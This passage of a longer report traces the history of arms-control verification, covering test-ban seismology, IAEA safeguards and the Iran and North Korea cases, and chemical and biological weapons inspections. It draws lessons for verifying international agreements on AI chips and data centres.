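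All of this rested on only three explosions. Both estimates of Rainier's magnitude had a margin of error of 0.4, about twice the size of the correction. The scientists who first presented the analysis to the Western negotiators thought the correction fell within experimental error.

A second setback came from Teller, who had asked colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory and the RAND Corporation to look for ways around the Geneva system. Albert Latter of RAND, Richard's brother, came up with the most convincing one. When a bomb goes off in a tight hole, it permanently deforms the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Bethe, who had told the Geneva conference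 that muffling would not work, accepted the theory.

Officials kept decoupling secret for most of 1959 because they didn't want to tell the Soviets how to cheat. As a result, critics of the ban argued in public about Hardtack II, though decoupling worried them more, and supporters had no chance to reply to that concern.

The White House set up a panel under Lloyd Berkner to see whether the Geneva system could be rescued. The panel thought that a country hiding a test could probably reduce its apparent size only about tenfold, depending on the rock, so a 10-kiloton test would look like one kiloton. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1959 and 1960 generally supported Latter's theory but gave a reduction factor below 300. Building a cavity for a nuclear test proved difficult even when it didn't have to be secret. In 1962 the Pentagon planned one for a 0.1-kiloton bomb at a cost of $3.2 million,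 and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

The two sides sent scientists back to Geneva in late 1959 to review the new data. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes how they split along national lines over instruments, theories and data. The Soviets made a weak argument that the Hardtack II results did not count because the seismometers differed from those the conference had specified. They also objected, with better reason, that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two main tests were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The scientists could not agree on a joint statement.

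### What seismologists found later

Richards and Zavales compare Romney's 1959 testimony with what the field later accepted:

| Quantity | Romney in 1959 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations |
| Size of explosion that produces magnitude 4.75 | About 19 kilotons | About 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet test site |
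| Earthquakes a year in the USSR and China indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton test | 100 to 500 | About zero |

Romney's third figure apparently came from the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the size of the explosion in kilotons. The formula fitted a few Nevada tests, and nobody yet knew how much the result depended on the local rock. At the main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan, an explosion of the same size produces a much stronger signal.

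The conference had also picked the wrong method, first motion, which turned out to be very unreliable because seismologists often can't tell which way a trace moves first. Seismologists had more success comparing two kinds of wave. Earthquakes are much better than explosions at producing surface waves, which spread along the ground. In 1963 seismologists compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than those from any explosion of similar strength on short-period instruments. By the late 1960s this method and better instruments gave the United States the capability it had wanted in 1963, without any of the Geneva posts. Richards and Zavales estimate that the full Geneva network would have done about ten times better than that.

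The experts of 1958 were right that control was feasible, but largely by luck. The pessimists of 1959 were further from the truth, even though they had more data. Richards and Zavales wrote with hindsight, drawing on well over a thousand underground tests, and they are most confident in their verdict for tests that nobody tried to hide.

The correction came quickly because the US government paid for the research behind it. Before 1960, basic seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel recommended about $18 million a year, some 25 times as much, for research and better instruments, and the government spent roughly that. The resulting programme, Project Vela, included a worldwide network of about 125 standardised stations. Jacobson and Stein write that by 1963 the United States thought it could monitor Soviet underground tests from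 outside the Soviet Union as well as it had expected in 1958 to monitor them from inside.

### The quarrel over inspections

The 1958 report stated that the control organisation "can send" inspectors to the site of an unidentified event. Western governments wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. The Soviet Union, which feared espionage, wanted the control commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

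In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and let inspectors visit about 30% of unidentified seismic events, which the Americans expected to mean 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the magnitude limit in March but not the inspection quota, and they later offered three visits. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans lowered their demand to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev still offered two or three.

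If 20 inspections a year covered 30% of unidentified events, there would be about 67 such events a year. If inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test, they would have a 30% chance of exposing a single secret test and an 83% chance of exposing at least one of five. But by August 1962, Vela data had cut the expected number of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15. Three inspections would have covered 20% to 30% of those, close to the rate Washington had asked for in 1960.

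The comparison makes the Soviet offer look somewhat better than it was, because by then the United States also wanted to ban smaller tests, which more natural events resemble. Inspectors also couldn't count on finding evidence. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off took more than two months to find radioactive material. Still, by the end, the disagreement over whether to allow three visits or eight was mostly political.

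The rules about which events qualified for inspection also mattered. In 1960 the Soviets proposed allowing an inspection only if stations could locate an event within an area of 200 square kilometres, and excluding anything deeper than 60 kilometres. In December 1961 the United States fired a three-kiloton test called Gnome about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists' first calculations put it outside the 200-square-kilometre area where it had taken place and at a depth of about 130 kilometres, so the Soviet rules would have treated this nuclear test as an earthquake.

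### The partial ban of 1963

All three powers had stopped testing after the negotiations opened in late 1958. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and began a huge series of tests that it had clearly been preparing in advance. Scoville's prediction proved correct, since Moscow broke the moratorium openly. The American laboratories were much less ready. Their managers had not even let them buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test.

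In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It created no inspectorate, so each country relied on its own monitoring from outside the others' territory, known as national technical means. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made an extensive underground test programme a condition of their support.

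Fallout dropped sharply, but countries continued to develop weapons by testing underground. Six countries conducted more than 1,500 of these tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

### Was verification the real obstacle?

Richards and Zavales think that doubts about seismology did a lot to prevent a full ban, since the leaders of all three countries apparently wanted one. American demands also followed the science to some extent. As the Vela results came in, the United States asked for fewer inspections and agreed that countries could run their own monitoring stations under international supervision. This suggests that American concerns about verification were more than an excuse. President Kennedy also needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where some members sincerely worried about cheating.

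The US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a test ban as an isolated measure, regardless of what the seismologists found. Jacobson and Stein report that officials who disliked the ban found the demand for an enormous control organisation a convenient way to oppose it indirectly. They add that American offers were never generous enough to test Soviet intentions, so nobody can say whether Moscow would have admitted inspectors.

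Later events are strong evidence that verification was not the main obstacle. Seismology was good enough by the late 1960s, but governments did not agree on a full ban until 1996. Military leaders and weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and better seismometers did not change that. Verification probably mattered most to the undecided, including Eisenhower and the senators whose votes Kennedy needed, while doubts about it gave committed opponents a respectable argument. A reliable answer in 1959 on whether tests could be detected might have been enough to secure a full ban. By the time seismologists had one, the partial ban had dealt with fallout and so removed most of the public pressure.

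### Twenty years of joint trials

The next attempt at the technical problem went much better. In 1973 seismologists met in Geneva for more expert talks, and two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and that a permanent group with a political mandate was needed. The UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, in July 1976, and it worked until August 1996. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is a member's account of the group.

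The group had to specify a global network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would process the data. It then ran the system as an experiment. In the first large trial, in 1984, stations mostly sent short summaries of the signals they had recorded. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings over faster links, and up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. A third trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype data centre in Arlington, and more than 50 countries took part. By the time the trial ended in 2000, the centre had catalogued 99,212 events.

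Most of these events were natural earthquakes, so governments could learn how well the network performed without revealing anything about their weapons. In 1958 neither side had been willing to show the other how good its detection system was. A similar group for AI could test ways to count and monitor chips in ordinary data centres before any state accepted a limit.

Console is describing his own group's success, and the trials did not bring about the treaty. The group had worked for more than 17 years before formal negotiations opened in January 1994. But once governments were ready, they had a tested design and finished the text in under three years. The network they chose has 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as Penney had proposed. Fifty of them report continuously, and these alone can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

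### The 1996 treaty today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear test explosions, including those underground. Negotiators in Geneva could not reach the consensus their rules required, so the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from the international physicians' group IPPNW. The treaty organisation, CTBTO, announced in *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026.

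Even so, the treaty is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and several have not. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and China among the holdouts. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. In late 2025 the American and Russian governments both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny. The monitoring network is already running, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

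## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been sending inspectors to nuclear plants since the 1960s, while the test-ban organisation can't yet inspect anything. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and governments founded it in 1957. Under its system of checks, known as safeguards, countries run their own nuclear plants and foreign inspectors check them. The American consultants had rejected this kind of scheme in 1946.

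Since 1970 the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has made these checks compulsory for most of the world. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) explains that every member without nuclear weapons has to put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The treaty doesn't require this of the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, although they have volunteered some sites. Safeguards are therefore poor evidence that the two leaders in AI would open everything to inspectors. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile bases. It collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of breaking it.

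### How the IAEA audits a plant

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. The operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that enters or leaves, and periodically counts and measures what is on site. The national government sends the result to the IAEA within 30 days, with a list of every batch. Inspectors visit during the stocktaking or soon after. They compare the plant's records with the government's reports and measure some of the material themselves.

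The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" as the opening stock, plus everything added, minus everything removed, minus the closing stock. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships out 250 kg and has 545 kg at the next count, 5 kg is unaccounted for.

At a site that only stores fuel rods, the gap between recorded and measured nuclear material should be zero, because inspectors can count the rods. A plant that handles powders and liquids almost always has a gap, because some material sticks in the pipes and no measurement is perfect. The IAEA expects an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 0.2% at enrichment plants and 1% at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. If a plant extracts 800 kg of plutonium between counts, the uncertainty is 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. Analysts traditionally treat a gap as suspicious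 only when it exceeds two or three times the uncertainty, so a careful thief could take a bomb's worth of plutonium without raising suspicion.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission foresaw this problem in 1946, when it wanted international managers for both enrichment and plutonium extraction plants. Its argument still holds for plutonium extraction, but better measurement has weakened it for enrichment.

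The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspections. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Simple seals are loops of wire or optical fibre with unique markings, and electronic ones log every opening. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again, though the break doesn't prove diversion, because people break seals by accident. Radiation detectors can count bundles of used fuel as they leave a reactor, and digital authentication lets the IAEA confirm that the readings are genuine and came from that equipment.

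IAEA safeguards cover many sites with few inspectors. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks that year at over 1,300 sites. The IAEA has said that its core group of regularly deployed inspectors numbers about 275, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals. The consultants of 1946 thought a single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, but the IAEA mostly monitors the material rather than the workers, and uses instruments for much of that monitoring.

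### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA can't pursue every missing gram, so it has set a threshold called a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. Its timeliness goals state how soon it aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary. The IAEA may relax them where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared material.

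| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more U-235) | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Any of these inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
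| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals leave little or no warning for the most dangerous materials. A country with separated plutonium could have bomb parts within three weeks, before the inspectors' one-month deadline. This timeline assumes the country had already built and tested everything else, which few countries have done, and it would still need to assemble the bomb. Even so, the warning is far shorter than the year or more that the consultants of 1946 had hoped for.

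### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they pick items at random. Suppose a store holds N similar items, and a cheat has to empty d of them to get a significant quantity. If the inspectors check n items, each emptied item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping, so the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. To keep that chance down to b, the inspectors need to check about

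n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

items, rounded up.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans (N = 200), each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A significant quantity is 8 kg, so someone diverting that much would have to empty four cans (d = 4). If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing the diversion (b = 0.1), they need to check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or about 88 cans.

The result depends heavily on how many cans the cheat has to touch:

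| Plutonium in each can | Cans emptied to get 8 kg | Cans to check, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 180 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 137 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 88 |
| 0.4 kg | 20 | 22 |

A violation that requires many items is easier to detect because inspectors need to find only one of them. This would also help inspectors monitor AI training, since a large training run uses thousands of chips.

The cheat can respond by taking half the plutonium from each of eight cans. The inspectors would then need to check only 51 cans, but a quick radiation test might miss the loss, so they would have to measure the contents accurately, which takes longer. The formula assumes perfect measurements, so in practice the IAEA divides its sample between quick tests for large losses and precise ones for small losses.

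In 2001, the IAEA defined a "high" detection probability as 90% and a "low" one as 20%. At the low level, inspectors would check only 11 of the 200 cans. That might deter a government that fears exposure, but it would probably fail to detect diversion by a determined one.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All these checks start from a list that the inspected country drew up itself. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme, partly housed in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War.

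More sampling would not have helped. If a country lists 200 cans and hides another 50 elsewhere, inspectors can open all 200 and find nothing wrong. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same distinction to break AI verification into smaller tasks.

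Iraq also complicates a central claim of the 1946 report, that an operation is easy to discover if it is banned outright. Iraq ran a secret programme for years. But before 1991 the IAEA hardly looked beyond declared sites, so the case shows only that a secret programme can go undetected when inspectors barely look for it.

South Africa soon gave the IAEA a chance to test whether a declaration was complete. The country had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and it allowed inspectors to go anywhere at any time. They reconstructed the programme's history and satisfied themselves that it had ended. However, South Africa wanted them to succeed, and a government hiding something would not have cooperated as fully.

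### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing agreements, including environmental sampling. A team of two wipes surfaces with clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory analyses single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The share of U-235 in one particle can show that someone has handled enriched uranium and how enriched it was.

Inspectors still have to work out where traces came from. In 2003, swipe samples taken in Iran contained highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA took about two years to conclude that most of it had probably come from Pakistan on second-hand equipment. Inspectors also swipe their own hands and clothes before entering a site, in case they are carrying particles from somewhere else.

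Other changes needed new legal powers. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, under which a country must also declare its nuclear research, all the buildings on its nuclear sites, its manufacture of nuclear equipment, and its exports of such equipment. The first declaration is due within 180 days, with yearly updates and quarterly reports on exports. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants, and they get multiple-entry visas, which make it harder for a government to delay them with paperwork.

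The IAEA also uses intelligence from other governments, such as satellite images or records of suspicious purchases. A rival state may pass on only what suits it, so analysts compare its information with inspection results, public sources and the inspected country's declarations.

These reforms have gaps because they depend on consent. The Additional Protocol binds only countries that accept it. Some countries with very little nuclear material still have an older agreement that suspends both their duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to check. In a 2025 report, the IAEA warned that this significantly affects its ability to reach a credible conclusion about these countries.

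### What happens after a violation

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its director general reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states, which can decide by majority vote that a country has broken its safeguards agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. Ansari expects that an international inspectorate for AI would be just as dependent on states' consent.

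North Korea was the first major test of the new methods, and they succeeded at detection. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. Laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples contradicted this, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. When North Korea refused access to those sites, the Board referred it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

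A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and, in October 2006, tested a bomb. The IAEA had warned other governments more than 13 years before the test, and the freeze they negotiated in that time delayed the bomb but did not prevent it.

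Iran's case also moved slowly. An exile group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the Board referred Iran to the Security Council three and a half years later. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted broader inspections and limits on enrichment. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, cites Iran as evidence that inspectors can identify a violation decades before its consequences.

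On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing the nuclear sites. Inspectors have not returned to any of those sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) adds that a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged nuclear facilities again.

The IAEA has lost track of Iran's most important nuclear material. It last estimated the stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. That stock would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's 2001 goal was to detect diversion of such material within a month, but by late November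 2026 nobody had checked the stock for 17 months.

Diplomacy has not restored access. On 10 June 2026 the Board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access*, 2026). Two weeks later the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, predicted that inspections would resume under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026).

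Inspections had not resumed by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

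Iran says it is committed to resuming safeguards but can't discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Information that reassures treaty partners can also help an enemy choose targets, so this argument can't be dismissed just because it is convenient for a government with something to hide. A state asked to declare all its AI data centres might make the same objection.

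### Which tools would work for AI

Many people have called for an "IAEA for AI". Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets that debate aside and examines 24 of the agency's tools one by one. For each, she asks how hard an AI version would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

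| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because it needs no consent from governments or companies |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a country's obligations | Companies publish more about incidents, outside audits and attempts to break their models' safeguards | Medium, because companies have to be willing |
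| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware at a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand it |

Public databases and voluntary company reports would be the easiest tools to introduce for AI, but they would provide the weakest evidence. A public database can't reveal what a government has kept secret, and a company can leave damaging facts out of a voluntary report. The IAEA uses these sources to supplement compulsory accounts, which don't exist for AI.

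Krawec has no technical objection to listing chips and calls the idea conceptually sound. She rates hardware lists low because the institution they would need does not exist. A treaty could create one, so her rating is a better guide to what researchers can do next year than to what states could agree on.

Krawec notes that many of the other tools depend on measuring nuclear material. Seals, cameras and stocktaking would transfer fairly well to AI hardware. Chips can be counted individually, like fuel rods, so a correct count should leave nothing unaccounted for. Environmental sampling would not transfer, because a training run leaves no particles behind. Krawec suggests research on thermal images from satellites, which might show how much energy a data centre uses but not what it is computing.

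A fixed significant quantity would not work for AI either. The IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give the same values, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improve, and its members would probably argue about each change.

Checking what a model can do is harder still. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that inspectors who check capabilities need to be as capable as the people they inspect, unlike inspectors who check physical material. Someone can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb, but judging whether a new model could automate AI research takes expertise that is concentrated in the companies that build such models.

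The IAEA offers members nuclear technology and training in return for keeping to their obligations, and Krawec also suggests that an AI regime might have an equivalent. Access to advanced models or chips could attract countries that have neither, but it would be much less of an incentive for the United States and China.

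## Why chemical weapons are inspected and biological weapons are not

Companies handle poisons and grow microbes for ordinary commercial reasons, so a ban on chemical or biological weapons has to cover civilian industry, as controls on AI chips would. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, both forbid countries to develop, make or stockpile these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections under the chemical treaty. The biological treaty has no inspectorate, although governments spent most of the 1990s trying to add one.

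### How one ban became two

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war but let countries keep making them. When talks on a full ban began in the late 1960s, Britain and the United States wanted to deal with biological weapons first. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) sets out their official reasoning. Biological weapons had unpredictable effects, so a country that secretly kept some would gain no great military advantage, and a treaty would not need strict verification. Chemical weapons were more useful in battle, so a ban on them needed inspectors, whom the Soviet bloc refused to admit.

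Bernauer doubts that verification alone explains the difference, because armed forces valued chemical weapons and didn't want to give them up. Governments left inspectors out of the biological treaty because they thought biological weapons were nearly useless, not because anyone had shown that inspection couldn't work. The Soviet Union evidently thought they were useful, since it signed the treaty but secretly developed them. The world learned of this from defectors (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

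The chemical talks moved slowly until the 1980s, when Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at short notice that no government could refuse. The Soviet Union accepted most Western demands on verification in 1987, and negotiators could then work out what inspectors would do inside a chemical plant.

### Lists, declarations and routine inspections

The chemical treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. The lists, called schedules, settle which plants a country must declare and how closely inspectors look at them. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) describes the arrangement that negotiators reached:

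| Category | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest ingredients | Sarin | Countries may make only very small amounts, for purposes such as medicine and protection |
| Schedule 2: high-risk chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | Producers, processors and users above set amounts face the closest checks in industry |
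| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Only producers face checks, and these are lighter |
| Other organic chemicals | No list | Sites declare themselves if they make more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The last category fills a gap that worried several governments. A modern multi-purpose plant can switch quickly from a permitted product to a forbidden one, so inspectors who visited only the makers of listed chemicals would miss many plants that could make forbidden products. Some delegations wanted "deep and narrow" checks on a few plants, and others wanted "broad and shallow" checks on many. The compromise required a wide range of plants to make declarations, but it limited inspectors' access and delayed visits to plants in the last category until the fourth year.

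On a routine inspection, the team checks that the plant matches its declaration and isn't making anything it shouldn't. In *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Manley (2002) counted more than 1,200 inspections of all kinds in over 50 countries during the convention's first five years. He called the system a resounding success but listed unsolved problems with industry declarations and sampling.

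### What the trial inspections changed

Governments tested the inspections in their own countries before they finished the treaty. Bernauer lists 18 countries that reported trial results to the negotiators in 1989, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil and Japan. India said it had held a trial too. Most of the trials took place at plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals.

The trials exposed practical problems. In a multi-purpose plant, it was hard to say which equipment counted as the facility under inspection. The model agreements meant to govern each visit needed rewriting, and some of the instruments did not exist yet. The trials also showed that inspectors who audited a plant's records might need fewer chemical samples, which companies disliked giving. West Germany tested a short, random check of the kind it wanted for undeclared plants, and reported that a few hours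 were enough to show with a high degree of certainty that a site was making nothing forbidden.

Military sites were harder to inspect, because a government can't prove that a bunker contains no nerve gas without letting someone look, and the bunker may hold nuclear weapons. The solution was managed access, which lets the host hide whatever is secret and irrelevant to the inspection, as long as inspectors still get enough information to answer their question. Officials can cover equipment with sheets, lock away papers and log off computers. Inspectors can use X-rays or ultrasound to find out what a shell is filled with without opening it.

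Britain learned how to open sensitive sites to inspectors through six practice inspections. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes them from its author's experience as an adviser to the British delegation. In the early inspections, the hosts gave access little by little. Inspectors who struggled to get into a building and then found it empty became more suspicious and demanded to see more. The British then tried letting inspectors choose which parts of a site to see, up to a limit. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the team could enter any 20% of the bunkers. At a nuclear weapons factory, the hosts divided one very sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the team choose 20% of them.

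Cooper argues that letting inspectors choose where to look practically rules out hidden chemical weapons, because the hosts can't predict where they will go. That is too strong. If one of 40 zones held something forbidden, inspectors who searched eight at random would have a 20% chance of finding it. If four zones did, the chance of finding at least one would be about 61%. As in nuclear inspections, random checks work poorly against a small store, though a one-in-five risk of exposure might still deter a government.

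The trials also used British inspectors at British bases, who had no reason to steal secrets or invent violations. Even so, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that Britain concluded inspectors could check even nuclear weapons stores effectively without learning their secrets. Negotiators included managed access in the treaty. Without the trials, they would have had only each government's guess about what it could safely show.

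### Inspections on suspicion

Routine visits cover only declared sites. If a member suspects another of cheating elsewhere, the treaty lets it demand a challenge inspection at short notice.

By 1991 the US administration was reconsidering its own "anytime, anywhere" inspection proposal and considering a limited right of refusal. Other governments disagreed about how much warning the host should get. Some would accept only a few hours, others wanted 72 or 144, and one proposal was for six months. The 1992 draft let the accuser keep the location secret until 12 hours before the inspectors landed. The host then had up to 48 hours to prepare in a normal case and up to 120 in a difficult one.

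The draft also dealt with malicious inspection requests. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's governing council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. A suspected country would need 31 votes on today's 41-member council to block one. In the nuclear system, by contrast, nothing happens to a suspected country until a majority of the board acts.

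No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. The Conference on Disarmament note predicted that good routine inspections would make challenge inspections rare, but that can't be the whole reason there have been none, because governments have accused one another of serious violations. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure this effect.

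### The record since 1997

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon that its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of agent. Russia had warned in February 1992 that it might not meet the ten-year deadline for destroying them, so negotiators kept the deadline but allowed extensions until 2012 at the latest. Russia did not finish until 2017, and the United States did not finish until 2023.

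Syria is the hardest case. It joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy during a civil war. But the declaration was incomplete. International investigators concluded that Syrian forces later used sarin again, and also chlorine, which isn't on the treaty's schedules because industry uses so much of it. Members suspended some of Syria's treaty rights in 2021. Inspectors could show that Syria's account was inconsistent, but they couldn't search properly for what it had left out until the government fell in December 2024.

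Small amounts have also escaped notice in countries at peace. In March 2018, about five months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Russia had never declared any such agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies involvement.

### VEREX and the 21 measures

In 1991 members of the biological weapons treaty asked a group of government experts whether compliance with it could be verified too. The group, known as VEREX, was open to every member and met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. It had a purely scientific and technical mandate to find measures that could show whether a country held microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities" that no peaceful purpose justified, or equipment for using them as weapons. It also had to judge each measure by six criteria, including cost, effect on research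 and how well the measure separated permitted from forbidden work.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) gives the first list of 21 measures, which the group later revised:

| Kind of measure | Measures |
|---|---|
| Monitoring information | Publications; legislation; data on production and transfers; sharing between countries |
| Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications |
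| Watching from a distance | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Inspecting from off the site | Sampling; observation; auditing |
| Exchanging visits | International arrangements |
| Inspecting on the site | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examinations |
| Monitoring continuously | Instruments; resident staff |

The experts agreed that no single measure could settle whether a country was complying. A fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow a weapon, so a photograph of one proves little. They then examined five combinations to see whether measures did more together than separately. Inspectors can visit a site, for instance, to check whether it matches its declaration. The experts concluded that some combinations could help distinguish permitted from forbidden work, but that others might add to the weaknesses of the individual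 measures.

This finding is much weaker than it may sound. VEREX did not estimate the chance of catching a violator, and it said that the feasibility of all 21 measures was difficult to assess accurately. It also didn't recommend a combination of measures, because its mandate didn't include designing a system. The scientists at Geneva in 1958 had estimated how large an explosion their network would miss, but VEREX had no agreed list of agents or quantities on which to base a similar estimate.

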